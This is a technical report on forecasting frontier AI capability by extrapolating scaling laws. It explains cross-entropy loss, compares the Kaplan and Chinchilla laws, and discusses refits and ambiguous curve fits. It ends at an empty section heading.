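# Scaling-law extrapolation as a baseline for forecasting frontier AI capability

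## What a scaling-law forecast claims, step by step

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its prediction error falls in a regular way as developers make the model larger and train it on more text, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements of that decline. Developers use these curves to decide how to build their next model. Forecasters also extend them beyond the largest existing model to estimate a future model's error and, from that, how well it will answer exam questions or write software. The forecast is a quick, mechanical calculation from past measurements, a formula, and an assumption about how fast computing budgets grow.

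### Prediction error

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, a language model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

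The standard measure of error is cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.92 and 3.00, so the loss is their average, 1.18 nats. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the token with a probability of 0.05.

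Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 3.25. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.25 tokens. Some authors report "log-perplexity", which is just the loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on held-out text (text kept out of training). These correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.48, so the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40%.

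Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing which text and tokenizer were used. OpenAI measured these on its own codebase, and the same models would have different losses on novels or news. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens also tends to raise the loss per token, because each token contains more text to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, bits per byte, which is the total loss converted from nats to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, at 0.819, directly with OpenAI's models only because it had access to OpenAI's evaluation text and used the same tokenizer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman to that effect, along with the suggestion that other laboratories may need bits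 per byte.

No model can reduce its loss on real text to zero. For example, no amount of training reveals which name follows the words "my name is". The loss that a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. Nobody knows its value directly, so researchers estimate it when they fit the curve.

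### Compute and the power law

Developers can spend a training budget on two things. One is parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, whose count is N. The other is training tokens, whose count is D. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes, and a short calculation connects it to N and D. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4N. Over D tokens this gives

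C ≈ 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The factor of 6 suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses an unspecified constant instead because the value depends on the architecture.

In its basic form a scaling law is a power law with a floor:

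L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

L is the loss, L∞ the irreducible loss, and A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Moving the floor to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Hence the straight lines in so many published charts. On log-log axes equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Under a power law, every tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by the same factor, wherever on the line one starts.

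That factor is close to one. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, in a formula with no floor on the loss. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. A loss of 3.00 nats would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. An 11% reduction could still matter in practice, since only 0.08 nats separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's measure.

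Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. Zhao treats them as empirical regularities that hold within a controlled family of experiments, where the architecture, data mixture, optimiser, tokenizer and evaluation method stay comparable from run to run. Each scaling law describes a particular training recipe, which in this report means the architecture, data, optimiser and schedule that researchers hold fixed while they vary scale.

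### From a trained model to a score

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers whatever developers do to the model afterwards. They fine-tune it on worked examples of good answers, adjust it towards responses that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when, say, its program passes the tests. Pretraining loss belongs to the base model alone. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic.)

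A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and the benchmark score is the share that a model gets right. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while SWE-bench tasks require changes to real software. The score depends on the marking rule. Sampling from a model involves chance, so a model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next, and some evaluators count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Unlike a loss, a score cannot exceed 100%, and blind guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test earns 25%.

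### Baselines and backtests

A baseline is a simple, mechanical forecast that more elaborate forecasts must beat to be worth having. It may not be accurate. The textbook example in meteorology is the rule that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, and a numerical weather model that cannot improve on that rule is not worth running. In AI, the scaling curve can serve as a similar check on expert surveys and detailed models of technological progress.

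A backtest measures how accurate a forecasting method is. The forecaster hides the results of the larger or later models, fits the method to the rest, and compares its predictions with the hidden results. Zhao recommends a version of this for scaling laws, in which researchers fit the curve to small runs and check it against a bigger one. Zhao also advises looking at the pattern of the errors. If they are systematic rather than random, the formula may be leaving something out. For a loss forecast, the error is in nats or per cent. For a benchmark forecast, it is usually the average absolute error in percentage points.

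Forecasters judge a forecast's average error by comparing it with that of a naive guess, such as the previous model's score. Even an average error of two points is poor if scores on the benchmark barely change from one model to the next and guessing "no change" would have missed by one. If the naive guess misses by 10 points on average and the scaling forecast by 6, the scaling forecast reduces the average error by 40%.

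### Three uses of one curve

Scaling laws have three uses, and success in one does not establish success in another.

Planning a training run is the most modest use of a scaling-law forecast, because the curve only has to rank the options correctly. If it put every option's loss 0.1 nats too low, the choice would be the same. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer often knows its compute budget in advance and can typically train a very large model only once, so it has to choose the model's size well the first time. They trained more than 400 smaller models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the losses. For the compute budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, the curves predicted that a model about four times smaller, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher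 on a wide range of benchmarks.

Predicting a loss is more demanding because the value itself has to be right. The forecaster gives a figure in nats for a run that hasn't happened yet, and the developer can check it when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues also made a related prediction within a single run, extending the early part of its training curve to estimate roughly what loss much longer training would reach.

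Predicting a capability requires a further step, from the loss to what the model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the best size for Chinchilla but not what it could do, and they measured its 67.5% on MMLU afterwards. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note that scaling research has traditionally dealt with proxies such as pretraining loss, and that researchers have considered predictions of task performance unreliable. They propose leaving out the loss and fitting benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. In OpenAI's article, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, separates predicting the loss from predicting capabilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be.

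Laboratories, safety planners, outside evaluators and governments want different things from the loss curve. Laboratories have money at stake, and Kaplan cites forecasting a model's strength after pretraining as one example of why loss is an excellent research tool. Safety planners want warning. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A laboratory can respect such a limit only if it can tell beforehand which training run would break it. Outside evaluators have begun to work with the same data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to estimate how fast the loss was falling. For governments, the useful forecast is one of capabilities, with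 dates. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish observes that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that policy makers struggle to judge that rate because most research happens inside the laboratories.

### The forecast as an argument

A dated forecast of what leading models will score rests on four premises:

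1. Loss follows the fitted curve beyond the data to which researchers fitted it.
2. A given loss goes with a given benchmark score.
3. Leading models advance mainly by moving along that curve.
4. Forecasters know the growth of training compute well enough to put dates on the result.

Therefore, the curve and the growth of compute together yield the benchmark scores of leading models at a future date.

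An example with invented numbers shows where each premise enters. Suppose today's leading model used 10²⁵ operations and reached a loss of 2.00, and the exponent is 0.05 with no floor. Premise 1 implies that a model with ten times the compute will reach a loss of 1.78. The forecaster converts that loss into a score using a second curve, fitted to the losses and scores of earlier models. Suppose the curve gives 70%. Premise 2 justifies this conversion. The forecast so far describes a hypothetical model, built like its predecessors but bigger. Premise 3 justifies applying it to whatever model the leading laboratory actually releases. Premise 4 provides the date. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and if it doubles once a year, about 40.

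Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook because it isn't part of the fitted equation. A laboratory might find a better recipe and reach a lower loss with the same compute, which would put its model below the old curve. It might also improve its post-training, which would raise the score without changing the pretraining loss. The premise allows for some of both, as long as most of the advance from one leading model to the next comes from more compute under a broadly similar recipe.

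Some forecasts need only some of the four premises. A laboratory forecasting the loss of its next run, with the recipe settled, needs only premise 1, and it needs premise 2 as well if it also wants to forecast a score. Krajewski and colleagues fit accuracy directly to compute, which replaces both premises with the single assumption that the fitted curve holds beyond the data. A forecast about leading models in general, whoever builds them, also needs premise 3. Premise 4 is necessary only if the forecast includes a date.

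## The two laws: Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022)

The first premise needs a curve to extend, and most work on scaling starts from one of two papers. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their power laws in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, published a different formula in 2022 and argued that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. The two laws predict similar losses up to about 10²² operations, but their predictions differ by more than half a nat at 10²⁶.

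### The Kaplan law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It holds 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, which are the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers for the network. The researchers left embeddings out because models of different depths then fell on a single line, but this choice later turned out to matter a good deal.

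Kaplan et al. (2020) found that a model's loss depended far more on its size than its shape. With the parameter count held fixed, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They could therefore describe a model by its parameter count, N, alone, and simple power laws fitted the results.

If a model has plenty of text and trains almost until further training stops helping, only its size limits it:

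L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

If the model is large but has only D tokens to learn from, and training stops once the loss on held-out text no longer falls:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

And if the developer has a fixed amount of compute and divides it in the best way between size and training:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

Here C is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. C is also an adjusted figure, C_min in the paper's notation. Most runs processed a batch of about half a million tokens for each parameter update, which wastes compute while the loss is still high, so the researchers estimated how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. Without that adjustment, the exponent is 0.057.

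Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the text multiplies it by 0.94. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no meaning of their own. None of the formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends had to level off eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

Another formula covers a model that is short of both parameters and text:

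L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D.

N_c, D_c and the two exponents play the same roles as in the separate laws, with slightly different fitted values. The combined law implies that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They based their advice on allocating compute on a fit to the loss during training, which adds a term for model size, with an exponent of 0.077, to a term for the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.76. The term for steps shrinks so quickly that a model soon gets most of the benefit of longer training, and after that only a larger model helps much. The best model size therefore grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of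 tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text, and training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and reported at most a slight departure from the power law. Other developers trained Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

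### Where the Kaplan curves cross

Kaplan and colleagues devote a section of the 2020 paper to why its scaling laws cannot all hold indefinitely. If compute (C) is allocated as they recommend and the model sees each token only once, the amount of training text (D) grows as C^0.26. The lowest loss attainable with that text falls as D^−0.095, and therefore as about C^−0.03. Under the compute law, loss falls faster, as C^−0.050. On log-log axes these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must meet. Beyond that point, the compute law gives a lower loss than the amount of text allows.

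Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, with around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They added that the figures could be out by an order of magnitude in either direction. Using the rounded constants printed in the paper is enough to move the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats. They expected their laws to break down at or before the crossing, which they thought was still many orders of magnitude away. But GPT-3, from the same year, used about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, within a factor of three of their central estimate of the compute at the crossing.

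They also guessed that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same inconsistency in models of small images and were not certain how it resolves. They hypothesized that larger models learn more from each token, until they learn everything they can from the data in one pass. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve, and the best split between model size and data might also change.

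Kaplan and colleagues also cautioned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared loss with economic growth, whose smooth total does not show the particular technologies behind it. A forecaster could therefore predict every loss correctly and still miss an important change in capability, which is a difficulty for the second premise.

### The Chinchilla law

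Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined how to split a fixed budget, using larger models. Most of their 400-odd models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best split in three ways.

In one method, Hoffmann et al. (2022) trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then picked out the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. In another, they set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the smaller ones more text to use the same compute. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had seen too little text. That size grew as C^0.49. Repeating the second method on two other datasets gave exponents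 of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

The remaining method was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from the formula by a short calculation. A fixed budget ties size and text together, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

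L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger N lowers the size term and raises the data term. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In other words, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more text. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

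If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much text. The published constants give 0.46 for size and 0.54 for text. All three methods therefore imply much more text than the Kaplan law does. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

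Because the Chinchilla formula is a sum of separate terms for model size and text, it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. The joint Kaplan formula raises its sum to a power, so the benefit of extra text depends on model size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two grids of training runs, 538 configurations in all, and found that extra text helps larger models more. The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but off by several per cent at the corners, where a model had far too much or too little text for its size. The paper's formula keeps the Chinchilla terms and floor but raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which cuts the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

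Even so, the Kaplan formula as published extrapolated less accurately than the Chinchilla formula in one comparison. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits both formulas to models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, then uses them to predict results for models with other ratios. The average R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for the Kaplan formula and 0.78 for the Chinchilla one.

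### The test against Gopher

DeepMind used 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they built Chinchilla at the top of that range. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points higher than Gopher. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects and worse on four. Its score was also above the 63.4% that 73 human forecasters had on average expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year later.

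A smaller experiment compared the two laws directly. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under the Hoffmann analysis. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than the split between model size and training text. It also had a newer optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a trial on a 680-million-parameter model, the optimiser changes alone clearly lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's gain on MMLU may come from these other differences. Hoffmann et al. had no other comparable pair of runs at that scale. They also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a straight line would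 suggest, so even their smaller recommended sizes might be too large for the biggest compute budgets.

### Why the two laws disagree

The gap between the model sizes implied by exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 grows quickly with compute. If compute rises a thousandfold, the optimal model becomes about 155 times larger under the Kaplan law and about 32 times larger under the Chinchilla law.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, and the decline helps reduce the loss. The 2020 runs all followed a single schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had hardly begun to fall, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for 10 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these higher losses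 in short runs distorted the estimate of the best split.

Two studies from 2024 found that this explanation, though plausible, accounts for little of the gap. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) began with a close copy of the 2020 set-up and corrected it in stages. They did over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and measured the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

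| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer included in the count | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are close to 0.88, the exponent Kaplan et al. found before their batch-size adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

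The biggest single change comes from including the output layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 count left it out along with the embeddings. This understates the computation by roughly 10% for the largest models Porian and colleagues trained and by roughly 90% for the smallest. The warmup was also a problem for small models because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, so they needed extra text just to get through it. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run moved the exponent by only about 0.03. Decay lowers the loss, especially in larger runs, but hardly changes which model size is best.

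Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by algebra. From the list of Chinchilla-family models they worked out how the total number of parameters depends on the number without embeddings:

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3).

The second term dominates in small models and is negligible in large ones. A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. The second model is a thousand times larger on the Kaplan count but only about 180 times larger in total parameters. When models are small, size therefore grows much faster on the Kaplan count than in total parameters.

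Pearce and Song then assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct, used it to generate training curves for models of the sizes in the 2020 study, and analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The best model size grew as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which published constants they used. The 2020 methods would therefore give an exponent very near Kaplan's even if the Chinchilla formula were correct. Five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, showed the same pattern, with an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were excluded.

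The same exercise partly explains why the Kaplan law has no floor. In the Chinchilla law, the loss above the floor falls as about C^−0.16 or C^−0.18, again depending on the constants. Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to the simulated small models and got about C^−0.07, close to the unadjusted Kaplan result of C^−0.057. The curve without a floor fits well over that range, so the 2020 data gave little reason to add one.

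Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents to how parameters were counted, while Porian and colleagues found that correcting the count closed less than half of it. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song's simulation only had to reproduce the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues' experiments started at about 0.85. Both studies used small models, but this matters little here because the errors they identify shrink as models grow. The Chinchilla exponent, which comes from larger models, is the better guide for large training runs.

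### The same budgets under both laws

For a worked example it is better to use the constants of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who refitted the formula to data recovered from a chart in the original paper after finding errors in the published fit:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Substituting these constants into the expressions for the best split gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's compute budget, very close to what DeepMind used.

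Gopher has N = 2.8 × 10¹¹, and raising that to the power 0.3478 gives about 9,580, so the size term is 482.01/9,580, or 0.050 nats. The same calculation gives the other entries. The last row describes a hypothetical model with a budget of 10²⁶ operations and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the budget is C = 120N², so N is about 913 billion.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
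|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 0.033 | 0.029 | 1.88 |

Most of Gopher's loss above the floor comes from having too little training text. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but its additional data lowers it by more, for a net reduction of only 0.026 nats, about 1.3% of the loss. Even so, by the same formula, a model with 20 tokens per parameter could have matched Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, half of what the 6ND rule gives for Gopher.

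This small difference in loss accompanied a gain of over 7 points on MMLU. Other estimates of the loss difference are somewhat larger, with the original unrounded constants giving about 0.05 nats. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues measured perplexities of 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for Chinchilla, whose logarithms differ by 0.08. They advised caution about that comparison because Chinchilla trained on four times more data and may have seen more of the test text. Even so, an error of a few hundredths of a nat in a loss forecast can be as large as the entire difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

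The Kaplan law needs only the compute. A budget of 10²⁶ operations is about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days, and if the developer spends all of it efficiently,

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 1.16 × 10⁶)^0.050 ≈ 1.32 nats.

This is far below the 1.88 from the refitted Chinchilla law, and below even that law's floor. The two curves start out close together:

| Training compute (operations) | Kaplan law | Refitted Chinchilla law, 20 tokens per parameter |
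|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.88 |

*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, plotted much the same comparison with the original constants. Its author thought most readers of the Chinchilla paper had missed the difference.

The losses in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the Kaplan law describes loss on WebText2, the Chinchilla law describes loss on DeepMind's MassiveText, and the two tokenizers differ. The close agreement at 10²² operations is therefore partly luck, and the gap between 1.32 and 1.88 overstates or understates the real disagreement by an unknown amount. Percentage changes are safer to compare, because changing the tokenizer should multiply every loss by about the same factor, as Kaplan and colleagues assumed. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, the Kaplan loss falls by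 21% and the Chinchilla loss falls by 4%.

Kaplan and colleagues would probably not have defended the 1.32 figure, since 10²⁶ operations is more than a hundred times beyond the point where they expected their law to break down. The Chinchilla formula has no such breakdown point, because its compute curve and its limit on what a given amount of text can achieve come from the same equation and so cannot conflict. But at 10²⁶ operations, the floor makes up 97% of the loss the formula predicts, so a forecast at that scale depends mostly on the estimate of the floor.

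## How far a fitted loss curve can be trusted beyond its data

A loss curve can fit every existing training run and still mispredict the next one. Its constants may be wrong because the fitting went wrong or because the runs didn't provide enough information to determine them. The formula may have the wrong shape, which better constants can't fix. Or the next run may use different data or training methods, so the old curve no longer applies. Researchers have found all three kinds of problem with the Chinchilla law, which they have probably checked more closely than any other scaling law.

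### Errors in the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish a table of the losses from their individual runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of them from a chart in the paper by reading each point's position and colour from the image file. The chart showed loss in 256 shades of colour, so each recovered value is accurate to about 0.01 nats. They excluded five more runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, whose losses were much higher than those of other models with similar compute. The published formula fitted the 240 remaining points badly, and its errors did not centre on zero.

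Part of the problem was that the paper rounded the data exponent to 0.28, while its source files had 0.2849. For a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens, this inflates the data term by about 13%. The rest of the problem came from the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants and stops when further changes barely improve the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had given it the average error per run instead of the sum, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so it stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

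The early stop also explains the paper's very narrow confidence intervals. The paper reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Researchers usually obtain such a range by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the estimate varies. Here each search ended close to where it began, so the estimates hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Intervals shrink only with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have taken about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

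The refit made the constants more useful for planning. For a model on Chinchilla's scale, the published constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, in line with the paper's other two methods and the ratio DeepMind used.

Two later studies support the corrected result. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, extracted 115 points from the Chinchilla paper's chart of runs at fixed compute budgets, using software that reads coordinates at the precision stored in the file. Their interval for the exponent is about 0.045 wide and centres on 0.50, so imprecise tracing cannot explain the earlier correction. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported parameter counts of all 50 models in the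 Chinchilla paper differ from those given by a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whether they refitted with the reported counts, the formula's counts, or a third set that nearly matches the reported ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the models' parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number barely changed the fitted exponents. Adding a constant to every count, as a researcher might by including embeddings, changed the fit more. Across the constants they tried, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the loss floor from 1.57 to 1.90 nats. The best ratio of text to parameters also began to drift with compute.

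So model size and data should still grow at about the same rate. That is not enough to forecast loss, as applying the two sets of constants to the same budgets shows. Both columns below assume 20 tokens per parameter, and the published constants are unrounded.

| Training compute (operations) | Published constants, floor 1.69 | Refit, floor 1.82 | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.92 | 2.93 | 0.01 |
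| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.03 | 0.04 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.88 | 0.08 |

The curves almost coincide in the first two rows, which lie within the range of the original experiments. At 10²⁶ operations, they differ by 0.08 nats, which is as large as the drop in loss that the refitted law predicts between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations.

### Curves that fit equally well

One curve in this case came from a faulty search, but *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that a better search may not settle the matter.

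The fitting loss is a single number that measures how badly a set of constants matches the data. The standard version takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss for each run. It squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs do not dominate, and then averages over the runs. The best fit is the set of constants with the lowest fitting loss, but many other sets do almost as well. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for the collection of all those whose fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest, say 1%, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

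Curves that all pass close to the observed points must be close to one another there, but they can diverge beyond the data. A curve with a high floor and a steep exponent can nearly match one with a low floor and a shallow exponent for several orders of magnitude, then flatten while the other keeps falling. The fitting program returns only one of these curves, and which one can depend on where its search began.

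Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the spread on four published sets of language-model runs:

- 123 of the Chinchilla runs, using up to 3 × 10²¹ operations each
- 133 runs from Meta's work on Llama 3, up to 10²²
- 149 runs by Krajewski and colleagues, up to 3.8 × 10²²
- 81 runs from an open project called Delphi, up to 3.6 × 10²⁰

For each set, they fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard procedure, starting the search from 3,125 points. They then looked for two other sets of constants that fitted at least as well, one giving the highest loss and one the lowest at 300 times the largest compute in the data, again with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of data.

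The standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so requiring a rival curve to be "at least as good" was sometimes a lenient test, and better optimisation would narrow the range of rival curves. But the search for extreme curves was not exhaustive and may have missed some that lie further apart. The researchers did not have the computing budget to prove how wide the range is for nearly perfect fits of the five-constant formula. The result also does not show that the extreme curves are as likely as those in between.

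A factor of 146 in compute makes little difference to the predicted loss, because the curve is so flat by this stage. On the refitted Chinchilla law, starting near 10²⁴ operations, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats and 146 times lowers it by about 0.09, or 3% to 4% of the total. The factor is a serious problem for forecasting when a given loss will be reached. If compute doubles every six months, a factor of 14 is nearly two years and a factor of 146 is more than three and a half.

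### The floor and the shape of the curve

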